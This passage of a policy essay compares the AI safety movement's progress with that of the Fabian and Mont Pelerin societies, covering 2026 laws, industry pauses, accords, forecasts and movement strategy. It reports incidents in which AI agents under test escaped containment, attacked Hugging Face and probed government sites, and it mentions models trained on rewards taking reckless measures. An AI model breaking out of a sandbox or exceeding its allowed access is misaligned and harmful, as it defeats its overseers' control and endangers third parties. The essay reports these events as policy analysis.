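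The states' other defenders also agree only partly with the field. On 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress to leave states their powers over consumers, workers and children, but thought the federal government should handle national and international risks, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia told a panel in December much the same about catastrophic risks, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. A compromise that kept state rules on chatbots for children but gave up those on catastrophic risk would satisfy many of the people who have prevented pre-emption.

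### Promises and pauses

The best-known promise to pause was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, under which the company would pause training if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. The promises made in Seoul followed a similar idea. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This weakened the policy when it was most needed, because a company is most tempted to skip precautions when its rivals are close behind. Anthropic argues that stopping alone would only let less careful companies take the lead. That is a reasonable argument for binding every company by law, but it already applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

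Other people in the industry began asking for a collective slowdown a few months later. AI company staff published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they improve their models, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman matched that commitment the same day, while Musk and Hassabis praised the essay but promised nothing, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Six weeks later Anthropic publicly filed to sell its shares on the stock market. The sale will give it many more owners who would lose money if it slowed down.

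Coordinating a slowdown may also be illegal. A week after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. Antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to sell a worse product or to improve it more slowly. The suit may fail, but company lawyers will know the risk. Congress could most surely remove it by requiring or permitting the slowdown.

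OpenAI stopped some of its work because its agents had broken out of tests. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes this as a shift of resources towards safety. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them had got onto the internet ("OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...", Associated Press, September 2026). It also cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

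OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. It resumed training on 1 October, after teams of its own agents had tried to break out and it had fixed the weaknesses they found. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had earlier found other weaknesses in its systems and had not verified all the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause letter of 2023 had asked every company to stop for at least six months. OpenAI stopped alone, set its own conditions for restarting, and decided when it had met them. The pause was still more than any company had done in response to the letter.

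On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's company and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to four layers of checks:

1. controls on each model during training and use, including controls to stop it hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team to make sure the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor;
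4. an independent committee of the board of directors to receive the reports.

These are sensible measures, and people in AI safety had proposed most of them before. But no one can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The text states only that the promises might become law "over time". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) compares the accord with the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from similar companies in 2023. The Associated Press reported it under the headline "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (September 2026).

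### Were the incidents of 2026 a second opening?

The incident that affected politics most came in July 2026, when agents OpenAI was testing escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed other cases over the next few months.

July 2026 meets the test for the opening marker, because senior politicians outside the movement had to respond. Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September but signed an accord on AI safety before the end of the month. In October he appointed the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a task force that must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The Federal Trade Commission sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty-six state attorneys general of both parties wrote to Congress asking it to regulate AI immediately. *ATTORNEY GENERAL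 RAOUL CALLS ON CONGRESS TO PROTECT AMERICANS* (2026), the Illinois Attorney General's summary of their letter, explains that companies train models by rewarding them for reaching goals, which leads the models to take reckless measures. People in AI safety had been giving roughly that explanation for ten years.

This opening also suited the field better than the first. After ChatGPT, people in AI safety still had to persuade politicians that a capable machine might escape control, whereas in 2026 politicians could read about cases where this had happened, though so far with limited damage.

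But public opinion is harder to interpret than the politicians' reaction. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. The question covered two subjects, and many people dislike data centres because of their noise or electricity use. A candidate might have won those votes by promising to block a local data centre, even if they never discussed the risk of human extinction from AI.

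The incidents have also led to very little binding law. The EU, California and New York had all passed their laws before July. In September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. In October three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. Prosecutors and regulators have mostly relied on older consumer protection laws. But five months is a short time for a legislature. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so they must have written most of it beforehand. It is the sort of ready-made plan that Friedman thought a movement should have available in a crisis.

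### Adoption and attention in the ledger

Sorting the gains by what people in AI safety asked for, rather than by date, makes it easier to separate laws from promises.

| Demand | The most the field has got | Binding? | Who else wanted it | Still in place in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A halt to training the most powerful models | OpenAI's pauses | No | Few people in office | No |
| Power to keep a dangerous model off the market | The EU's power to restrict or recall models | Yes | The European Commission, which treats AI as a product like any other | Yes, but never used |
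| Published safety plans and incident reports | Laws in the EU, California and New York | Yes, in New York from January 2027 | Anthropic, and state lawmakers tired of waiting for Congress | Yes, though Congress could override the states |
| Outside audits | The Illinois law | Yes | The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act | Yes, with the same risk |
| Reports to Washington on large training runs | Biden's order of 2023 | Yes, until January 2025 | Biden's national security officials | No |
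| Liability for disasters | A Californian law that stops companies pleading that an AI acted on its own | Yes | People suing over harm from chatbots | Yes, but the wider liability in SB 1047 never became law |
| Government testing of models | The British and American institutes | No | The AI companies | Yes, under new names |
| Company promises to stop at a dangerous level | The Seoul commitments and Anthropic's policy | No | The governments that met in Seoul | Only in part |
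| International limits | Summit declarations and the call of September 2026 | No | The governments that signed them | Yes, as statements |

The White House accord, Amodei's essay, the staff letter, the subpoenas and the exit poll are evidence of attention, as is the AI safety caucus that more than two dozen House members have joined since the election. Although any of these could lead to a law, none obliges a company to do anything new about catastrophic risk.

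Governments have mostly required companies to disclose information. A company in California must write a safety plan and follow it, but it can choose a weak plan. Illinois has also added someone to check that companies comply. Only the EU lets officials order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, but that power may begin only once the model has reached the market.

A lenient reader could date adoption to 2024, when the EU passed its AI Act. The Act is binding in a market of some 450 million people and meets several demands that people in AI safety had published in 2023. A stricter reader would say adoption has not happened yet, because no government has enacted the field's central demand, that nobody should build a machine they cannot control. The leading companies are nearly all American, and the United States has no national law requiring them even to publish a safety plan.

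It is also hard to say how much of the binding law the field caused. The evidence is strongest in California, where the field's lobbyists co-sponsored the bill that Newsom vetoed, and the veto led to a successor bill. The evidence is weaker in Brussels, because the Commission proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT was released and for reasons other than the field's. The field's clearest contribution there is in the details of the code of practice, much as the Fabians' was in the amendments to the Education Act of 1902.

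## The three timelines side by side

The table below gives the date of each phase marker for all three movements, with the years since founding in brackets. The Mont Pelerin dates are for Britain. Cells marked "contested" also show a reasonable alternative date.

| Phase marker | Fabian Society | Mont Pelerin Society | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | 1884 (0) | 1947 (0). Contested: 1938 | 2000 (0). Contested: 2005 or 2014 |
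| Programme | 1889 (5) | 1944 (3 years before founding). Contested: 1962 (15) | 2014 (14). Contested: 2008 (8) |
| Institution | 1895 (11). Contested: 1890 (6) | 1957 (10) | 2005 (5). Contested: 2001 (1) |
| Permeation | 1892 (8). Contested: 1891 (7) | 1975 (28). Contested: 1947 (0), if professorships count | 2017 (17). Contested: 2016 (16) or 2023 (23) |
| Opening | 1939 (55). Contested: 1942 (58) | 1973 (26) | 2022 (22). Contested: 2026 (26) |
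| Adoption | 1945 (61). Contested: piecemeal from 1891 (7) | 1979 (32) | Not reached. Contested: 2024 (24) |
| Entrenchment | 1951 (67) | 1997 (50) | Not reached |

The Fabians' opening was the Second World War, which Britain entered in 1939, though the date would be 1942 if politicians only had to respond once the Beveridge Report was published. Adoption counts from the July 1945 election, which brought in the government that passed the main laws. The first of those laws dates from 1946, so a strict reading of the test would give 62 years instead of 61.

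Adoption therefore took 61 years for the Fabians and 32 for the Mont Pelerin Society. AI safety turned 26 in 2026, an age the Fabian Society reached in 1910 and the Mont Pelerin Society in 1973.

### What the older movements were doing at 26

In 1910 Beatrice Webb was campaigning for the Minority Report, which the Liberal government would ignore. The Fabians could point to some smaller gains, such as school meals and the miners' eight-hour day. The Labour Party had about 40 of the 670 seats in the House of Commons. The society's largest demands would not become law for another 35 years.

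The Mont Pelerin Society's position looked worse in the summer of 1973, less than six years before Thatcher took office. Edward Heath's Conservative government was controlling prices and wages by law. Keith Joseph, who would take charge of the party's policy two years later, was still running the health and social security department, one of the biggest spenders in government. Before oil prices quadrupled that winter, an observer could easily have concluded that Hayek's long project had failed in Britain.

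At AI safety's current age, the Fabian Society was 35 years from adoption and the Mont Pelerin Society was six. Governments would adopt AI safety's central demands in 2061 if it kept to the Fabians' schedule, or in 2032 if it kept to the Mont Pelerin schedule. These dates are 29 years apart, which is longer than AI safety has existed.

Most of that gap comes from the wait for an outside event. The Fabians waited 55 years for their opening and the Mont Pelerin Society waited 26, but each then reached adoption in six years. The match is partly luck, since dating the Fabian opening from 1942 would cut their six years to three. Still, the number of years since founding seems mostly to measure how long each movement waited for a world war or an oil crisis, which neither could control.

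AI safety got its opening sooner than the other two movements did, which left it less time to prepare. Eight years separated *Superintelligence* from ChatGPT. The free-market economists had 29 years between *The Road to Serfdom* and the oil crisis, and the Fabians had 50 between *Fabian Essays* and the Second World War.

### Moving the start and the finish

Counting from a different marker changes the answer a good deal, even when we use the same marker for all three movements.

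| Counting from | AI safety's age in 2026 | When the Fabians were that age | When the Mont Pelerin Society was that age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding (2000) | 26 | 1910, 35 years before adoption | 1973, 6 years before adoption |
| Institution (2005) | 21 | 1916, 29 years before adoption | 1978, 1 year before adoption |
| Programme (2014) | 12 | 1901, 44 years before adoption | 1956, 23 years before adoption |

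People can make AI safety look close to success or still young by choosing where to start counting. Counting from the opening of the Future of Humanity Institute puts the field where the Mont Pelerin Society was in 1978, while counting from *Superintelligence* puts it where the Fabian Society was in 1901.

The founding dates are also disputed. If free-market liberalism began in Paris in 1938, it took 41 years to reach adoption, which fits Vaughan's figure of about forty years for its rise. AI safety at 26 would then correspond to 1964, and adoption would follow in 2041. Many accounts date the Singularity Institute's turn to safety to 2005. If AI safety began then, it is as old as the Fabians were in 1905 and the Mont Pelerin Society was in 1968. If it began in 2014, the corresponding years are 1896 and 1959.

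The choice of endpoint matters even more. Suppose payoff means the first time one of a movement's published demands becomes binding anywhere. The Fabians got free elementary schooling after seven years, Friedman and his colleagues got an end to US conscription after 26, and AI safety got a reporting duty for large training runs after 23, though it lost it within fifteen months. By this test, AI safety is doing about as well as the free-market economists did.

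If payoff means entrenchment, the Fabian Society took 67 years and the Mont Pelerin Society took 50. Counted from 2000, the same spans would end in 2067 and 2050 for AI safety. If Chile counts as the Mont Pelerin network's first real success, its ideas took 28 years to be adopted.

### Movements that waited and got nowhere

All these counts come from two successes, so they cannot tell us how often a patient movement succeeds.

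Suppose ten movements lectured, published and trained students in much the same way. One achieved its goal after 32 years, another after 61, and the other eight never did. Someone who had heard only of the two successes would expect a 26-year-old movement to succeed within 35 years, but judging by all ten, its chance of ever succeeding would be one in five.

Nobody has a list of all such movements, but Luke Muehlhauser's study for Open Philanthropy includes two that stayed marginal. Cryonics is preserving people at very low temperatures when medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Its advocates began in the 1960s, and by 2017 they had preserved only about 250 people. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for tiny machines that would build almost anything by placing atoms one at a time. Eric Drexler, who later worked at Bostrom's institute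 in Oxford, has promoted it since the mid-1980s. In 2003 President George W. Bush signed a law to fund nanotechnology, but the programme largely excluded Drexler and concentrated on more practical chemistry and materials science.

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology were both popular on the Extropians email list, where AI safety's founders met, so they are more closely related to AI safety than the Fabian Society is. They have also had plenty of time. Cryonics is now about as old as the Fabian Society was in 1945, and molecular nanotechnology has had some forty years, longer than the Mont Pelerin Society needed.

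Muehlhauser noticed that the two fields had made similar mistakes. Their advocates sought publicity before they had done much technical work, and they were rude about the scientists whose help they needed. Those scientists resented the attention, wrongly suspected that it had brought in large sums of money, and then shut the newcomers out. According to a history by a cryonicist, who may be biased, specialists in freezing living tissue changed the rules of their professional societies to keep cryonicists from joining. They also threatened to boycott the only company that made suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own.

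Muehlhauser is very unsure that any of this made a difference. The two fields may have stayed small simply because few scientists believed their ideas would work. That explanation is at least as plausible as his, and if it is right, better manners would not have helped the fields grow.

AI safety could have gone the same way. In 2010 it had a popular blog, an annual summit and very little technical research, and many AI researchers thought it absurd. From 2015 it took more care to win over mainstream researchers, first with the Puerto Rico letter and then with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". With Hinton and Bengio on its side, it no longer has the problem that cryonics had, but a movement can have scientists' respect and still lose every important vote.

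Muehlhauser's main case, bioethics, went much faster than the others. American doctors had traditionally been the authorities on medical ethics but had neglected the subject. When heart transplants and research scandals raised hard questions in the 1960s, theologians and philosophers took them up. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of medical schools did. Muehlhauser estimates that foundations and other early funders had spent only $10–20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s.

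Bioethicists succeeded because they chose a subject that the established profession did not want, while the cryonicists had to fight a profession that guarded its territory. Their success did not come from having waited longer. AI safety has been in both positions to some extent. Few computer scientists wanted to work on extinction risks in 2000, so the subject was open to anyone who did, but the companies that make advanced AI are paying attention to who should regulate it.

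### When the people and money arrived

AI safety did most of its growing very recently, so years since founding are not a fair measure of its progress beside the other two movements. If the field grew at a steady percentage rate between the head counts given earlier (at most 30 people in 2015, about 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025) and then stopped growing, people have done roughly 5,000 years of full-time work on it since 2000, about three quarters of it since 2022. These counts are rough and do not all cover the same kinds of work, but they would have to be badly wrong for most of the work not to be recent.

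Funding came even later. If the available figures cover roughly the same work, Coefficient Giving expects to commit more in 2026 than the total of about $850 million it committed over the previous ten years.

Within ten years the Fabians had hundreds of members and had given thousands of lectures. At the same age, AI safety consisted of one small institute in California, part of another at Oxford, and a website. So comparing the two movements at 26 means comparing a society that had been busy for two decades with a field that has been busy for perhaps five years.

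The early years of AI safety were also less useful because researchers had no system to study that behaved anything like the machines they feared. The Fabians could study slums and factories from their first day, but until recently AI safety researchers had to reason about imaginary machines. Some of that reasoning turned out to be useful, but MIRI gave up on much of its own.

Calendar years matter as well as years of work, because some parts of the process take time however much anyone spends. Friedman's lag between opinion and law is twenty years or more, and political careers are also slow. Attlee joined the Fabians in 1907 and became prime minister 38 years later. A student who became interested in AI safety because of ChatGPT and rose at the same speed would become prime minister in about 2060.

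People from AI safety have taken faster routes to influence, becoming government advisers and heads of research teams in their thirties, largely because hardly anyone older knew the subject. Advisers can draft laws, as the Fabians did in 1902, but they still need politicians who want to pass them.

### What a deadline changes

The Fabians could be wrong about timing and still succeed. If Labour had lost the 1945 election, they could have tried again at the next one. Delay harmed people, including everyone who died in a workhouse while the Poor Law lasted, but it did not make the cause hopeless. Hayek had something closer to a deadline, because he feared that central planning would end in tyranny, but he could not say when that would happen.

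Many people in AI safety think governments must act before an intelligence explosion begins. If they are right, the number of years since founding matters less than the share of the available time that has passed.

That share depends heavily on whose forecast we use. Members of the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, Kokotajlo thought it was as likely to arrive before mid-2028 as after, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His colleague Eli Lifland's equivalent date was mid-2030.

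The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts, together with "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. Its definition of artificial general intelligence is much more demanding. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times what a person would. In every occupation that is not mainly physical, it must beat a professional better than 90% of their colleagues on at least 90% of the useful desk work they do. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

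With a deadline of 2028, AI safety has used 26 of its 28 years, or 93%. With a deadline of 2050, it has used 52%.

These two forecasts are about different events, so both could be right. A company might stop needing programmers in 2028 even though no affordable AI could replace a good lawyer or manager until 2050. The 2050 date also leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel will not have agreed by 2100. With that included, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 and an even chance by the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine the median answers to two questions.

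The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates forward twice. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that AI was advancing at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, a scenario the group had published the year before. At 75% of that speed, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

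The most recent forecast is earlier still. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. This means, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. By that forecast, AI safety has used 96% of its time. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. This is much closer to the event in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which experts gave only a 25% chance of happening by 2039, even assuming it happens this century. Differences in definition can't explain the whole gap, so the two groups really disagree.

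The November forecast relies most on a report by METR. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the work. They would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters worked out that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They tried several ways of projecting the trend, which gave dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

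There are good reasons to be cautious about this evidence. Anthropic redacted the most important data, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. OpenAI published fuller data about itself soon afterwards and found only a small increase on a similar measure. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than in tests, and that the gap between the forecasts and real work is widening. Even within AI safety, people disagree about the 2027 date. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

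But the slower forecasters have a poor recent record. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts in April and May how long a software task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, their median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with the last 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most of the forecasts he checked concern test scores and revenue. Forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on employment and economic growth by now, so a panel whose forecasts about mathematics problems are too slow might still be right about lawyers.

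The choice of deadline matters more than the choice between the two older movements. On the Mont Pelerin schedule, adoption would come in 2032, four years after a 2028 deadline and 18 years before a 2050 one. On the Fabian schedule, it would come in 2061, after both. A movement that expected a 2028 deadline would have little use for a strategy that depends on teaching undergraduates, but if it expected 2050, it could still train a generation of officials.

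Since nobody knows which date is right, Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the critical events come later. Avoiding both faults is hard. An organisation that spends everything on an emergency campaign may have no money or credibility left if those events haven't come by the end of 2028, but one that saves both for the 2040s may never get to use them.

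This deadline differs from most in that the movement might be able to postpone it. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody slows AI down, but its members want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments enforced a five-year halt, the movement would have about five more years to win its other demands.

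## Is AI safety at its payoff stage or still early?

People who agree about every law, accord and pause since 2023 can still disagree about how far along AI safety is. Some would say its payoff has begun, and others that the field is still at an early stage. The field may also have gone through its stages in the wrong order, or the Fabians and the free-market economists may be the wrong movements to compare it with. Few people have argued for any of these positions in full, so each is at least partly a reconstruction.

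### The case that the payoff has begun

This position is almost entirely a reconstruction, and it has four premises:

1. The preparation is over. The field has researchers, money, institutes, and people inside companies and governments.
2. The opening came with ChatGPT in 2022, and perhaps again with the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.
3. The field's ideas were the ones at hand when politicians had to respond.
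4. People in power now act on those ideas.

Few people would dispute that there was an opening. But most work on AI safety dates from 2022 or later, which means that much of the preparation that was supposed to come before the opening happened after it.

The evidence that the field's ideas were available is better. People in AI safety proposed audits, incident reports and published safety plans before any legislature required them, and some of the politicians who wrote those laws are moving to Congress. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, a political group funded by Dario Amodei and other supporters of AI safety, spent more than $63 million on the 2026 elections. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53.

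That was an exaggeration. Leading the Future, a rival network that wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Many of them had safe seats, and most of those in close races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. But in June the network had helped defeat Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary, spending $8 million against him while Public First spent $15 million for him. Both groups largely stopped supporting candidates directly after the primaries, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). The national swing to the Democrats probably decided more of these seats than either group did.

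People in power now act on the field's ideas, if voluntary steps count as acting. Trump and six company leaders signed an accord that nobody can enforce, and OpenAI decided for itself when to end its pause.

The most damaging objection to this position is that governments and companies might have done the same things anyway, in which case the field predicted their actions but didn't cause them, and they don't count as a payoff. The law professor Kevin Frazier wrote in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024) that the pause letter had done nothing to slow AI down, and that regulation seemed not to have changed the companies' long-term ambitions. Some effective altruists add that *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* made dangerous machines familiar decades before Bostrom's book. They also note that companies have commercial reasons to study what goes on inside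 their models, because customers want reliable products.

Defenders of AI safety usually point to the institutes, testing organisations and trained researchers that the field has produced. These are means of reducing the risk, but they don't show that anyone has reduced it. The details of policy are better evidence of the field's influence. A film can make a minister afraid of AI, but it can't supply a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations or a method for testing whether a model could help to build a weapon. People in AI safety worked on both, and governments used them. So there is fairly good evidence that the field has affected what governments do about AI, but very little about whether it has made a catastrophe less likely.

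### The case that it is still early

One argument that AI safety is still early is that most of its binding laws require disclosure, few limit what a company may build, and none has yet lasted through a full term of a government that opposes it.

The field also lacks an agreed programme. MIRI wants an international ban on superintelligence, Anthropic wants to build it carefully, and many people in between would settle for audits. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, the AI policy commentator Anton Leicht argues that this disagreement is understandable because nobody yet knows which policies would be most useful. That depends on facts that keep changing, such as how good Chinese models are and how much of a model's ability comes from computing power used after its training.

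No one has proved that any alignment method would work on a machine much more capable than people. In 2026 the leading companies could not reliably keep even their existing agents inside a test environment.

Finally, AI safety has no party and no mass base. In a September poll of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Transformer reported that a March protest outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In May 2024 Frazier expected the next few months to show whether AI safety was a loose community with vague worries or a movement that could mobilise the public. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, with the support of several Democrats in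 Congress.

But a lack of binding law is weak evidence that a movement is early. AI safety's opening came four years ago. Four years after the Fabians' opening, in 1943, the Beveridge Report had been published but none of it had been enacted. At the same point, in 1977, the free-market economists had little more than Callaghan's monetary target. Both movements were two years from adoption, but anyone judging by legislation alone would have called them early.

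People who think the field is early can reasonably reply that it has no major party behind it. In 1943 Labour was already part of the government, and its constitution contained Webb's words. In 1977 Thatcher led the Conservatives. The Fabians and the Mont Pelerin Society each had a large party that wanted much of their programme and could expect to win an election before long. AI safety has sympathetic legislators in both American parties, but neither party has taken up its programme, and this difference matters more than the number of laws.

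### Should the field build a mass movement?

A party might take up AI safety if enough voters demanded it, and most Americans already say they want some of what the field wants. Labow reports that in the September poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. But "human control" is broad enough that someone who just wants a doctor to check a computer's diagnosis would also say yes.

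Americans worry more about other dangers from AI than about extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll for ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. In it, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 54% that it would increase inequality. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, the lowest figure for any danger in the poll. That is still a large share for an idea that made the White House press secretary laugh in 2023. But most people who want AI to slow down have reasons other than extinction, and people in AI safety disagree about whether to organise them.

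Leicht argued against it in September 2025. People join a movement for a simple demand and judge its leaders by that demand, as supporters of Brexit did. The policies that would make AI safer are complicated, and they change. A movement that had formed around stopping at the level of GPT-4 would by now be defending something obsolete. Its members would then drift towards causes that are easier to feel strongly about, such as jobs or dislike of large companies. Politicians could satisfy them with AI laws that did nothing about catastrophe. (One of his examples has aged badly. He thought a movement would regret having demanded rules above 10^25 operations, but the EU's AI Act still uses that figure.)

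Leicht also thinks a movement could spoil the support the field already has. In his view, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If donors to AI safety had paid to organise that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as fake. The public might also judge careful researchers by the most extreme protesters, especially if both had the same donors. He would prefer several small groups with narrow causes, such as artists who care about copyright.

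Supporters of a mass movement reply that the quiet approach has already failed. Some effective altruists point out that most of the large companies fought SB 1047, a moderate bill, as if it were radical. They argue that the field gains little from being moderate if moderate demands meet that much resistance. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will pass some AI legislation regardless, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape it. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance and children. He regards these issues as symptoms of the same problem that worries people in AI safety, which is that a few very rich people are building something powerful with no one to restrain them.

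In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, recommends the climate movement's mix of tactics. Insulate Britain made itself unpopular by blocking main roads, but it drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Rogers thinks such a mix works when everyone shares an overall goal, which for the climate movement is to slow and reverse warming. Critics of AI share no such goal. A screenwriter who fears for her job might be content with a contract clause that would do nothing for someone who fears extinction.

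Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, prefers the example of the campaign against the slave trade. Its supporters founded their committee in 1787 and combined pressure on members of parliament with mass public support. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, after twenty years, and abolishing slavery itself took about three more decades. The abolitionists reached their first great law much faster than the Fabians or the free-market economists, and AI safety is already six years behind their pace. But Miller has also chosen a success, and other mass campaigns have failed.

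The elections of November 2026 bear out part of what Leicht feared. Miller and colleagues report that Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio beat sitting Republicans partly by appealing to voters' unease about data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also gives data centres a large part in the key races. Voters' anger entered politics mostly through an issue secondary to AI safety. But it arose without the field organising it, which supports McCoy. If a popular movement against AI companies is forming anyway, people in AI safety can stay out of it, but they can't prevent it. Opposition to data centres also overlaps somewhat with AI safety, since a state that refuses new data centres for any reason makes it harder to train larger models.

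Both sides could also cite the violence of 2026 as evidence. In April someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's chat server. PauseAI, which forbids its members to do anything illegal, condemned the attack. A single attack can't show which side is right. Leicht had warned that extremists would damage the whole field's reputation. Transformer suggested nearly the opposite, that such attacks might result from raising an alarm without giving frightened people a peaceful way to act on it.

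### The case that things happened in the wrong order

Transformer defends one premise of this position, that the field warned people before it had a coalition. The rest of the position is a reconstruction. The Fabians and the free-market economists published their demands decades before their openings. When ChatGPT gave AI safety its opening, the field had *Superintelligence*, which contained few demands on governments. The Future of Life Institute published its list of policies five months later, and Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024.

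AI safety also reached companies before it reached governments. Its supporters held important posts at OpenAI and Google by 2017, about six years before they had similar influence on ministers. The older movements started with parties, councils, universities and newspapers.

Together these two facts could explain why so many of the field's gains are voluntary. In 2023 ministers wanted to act quickly but had no detailed bill ready. The companies had already begun to test their models for dangerous abilities, and several of their leaders were happy to promise more testing. Even California's later law leaves each developer to write its own safety plan.

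The older movements did not reach their markers in a fixed order either. It was reasonable for AI safety to approach companies first, because in 2017 a handful of them were making most of the decisions about advanced AI. Socialists in 1890 had to persuade governments, since only a government could nationalise a railway. The field has also had a second chance, because by July 2026 its allies in Congress had a bill nearly ready.

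Someone who thinks the order matters could accept all this and still point out that both older movements had their demands ready before their political openings came, which is the part of the order that matters in Kingdon's model. The bill that was ready in 2026 would not prevent anyone from building a machine they can't control. The field also still has its early ties to companies, and Anthropic was circulating its own, weaker draft within three months. If Congress passes strong rules in the next year or two, the field's late start will have done it little harm, but if Congress passes nothing, the argument that order matters will look much stronger.

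### The case that the comparison fails

Leicht supplies one premise of this position, about whether anyone can see success, and the others are a reconstruction from the field's history.

The founders of AI safety were impatient. Yudkowsky hoped to finish within ten years, and MIRI later turned to politics because it thought time was running out. Some later donors were more patient. Open Philanthropy, for example, studied how other fields had grown before deciding how to build this one.

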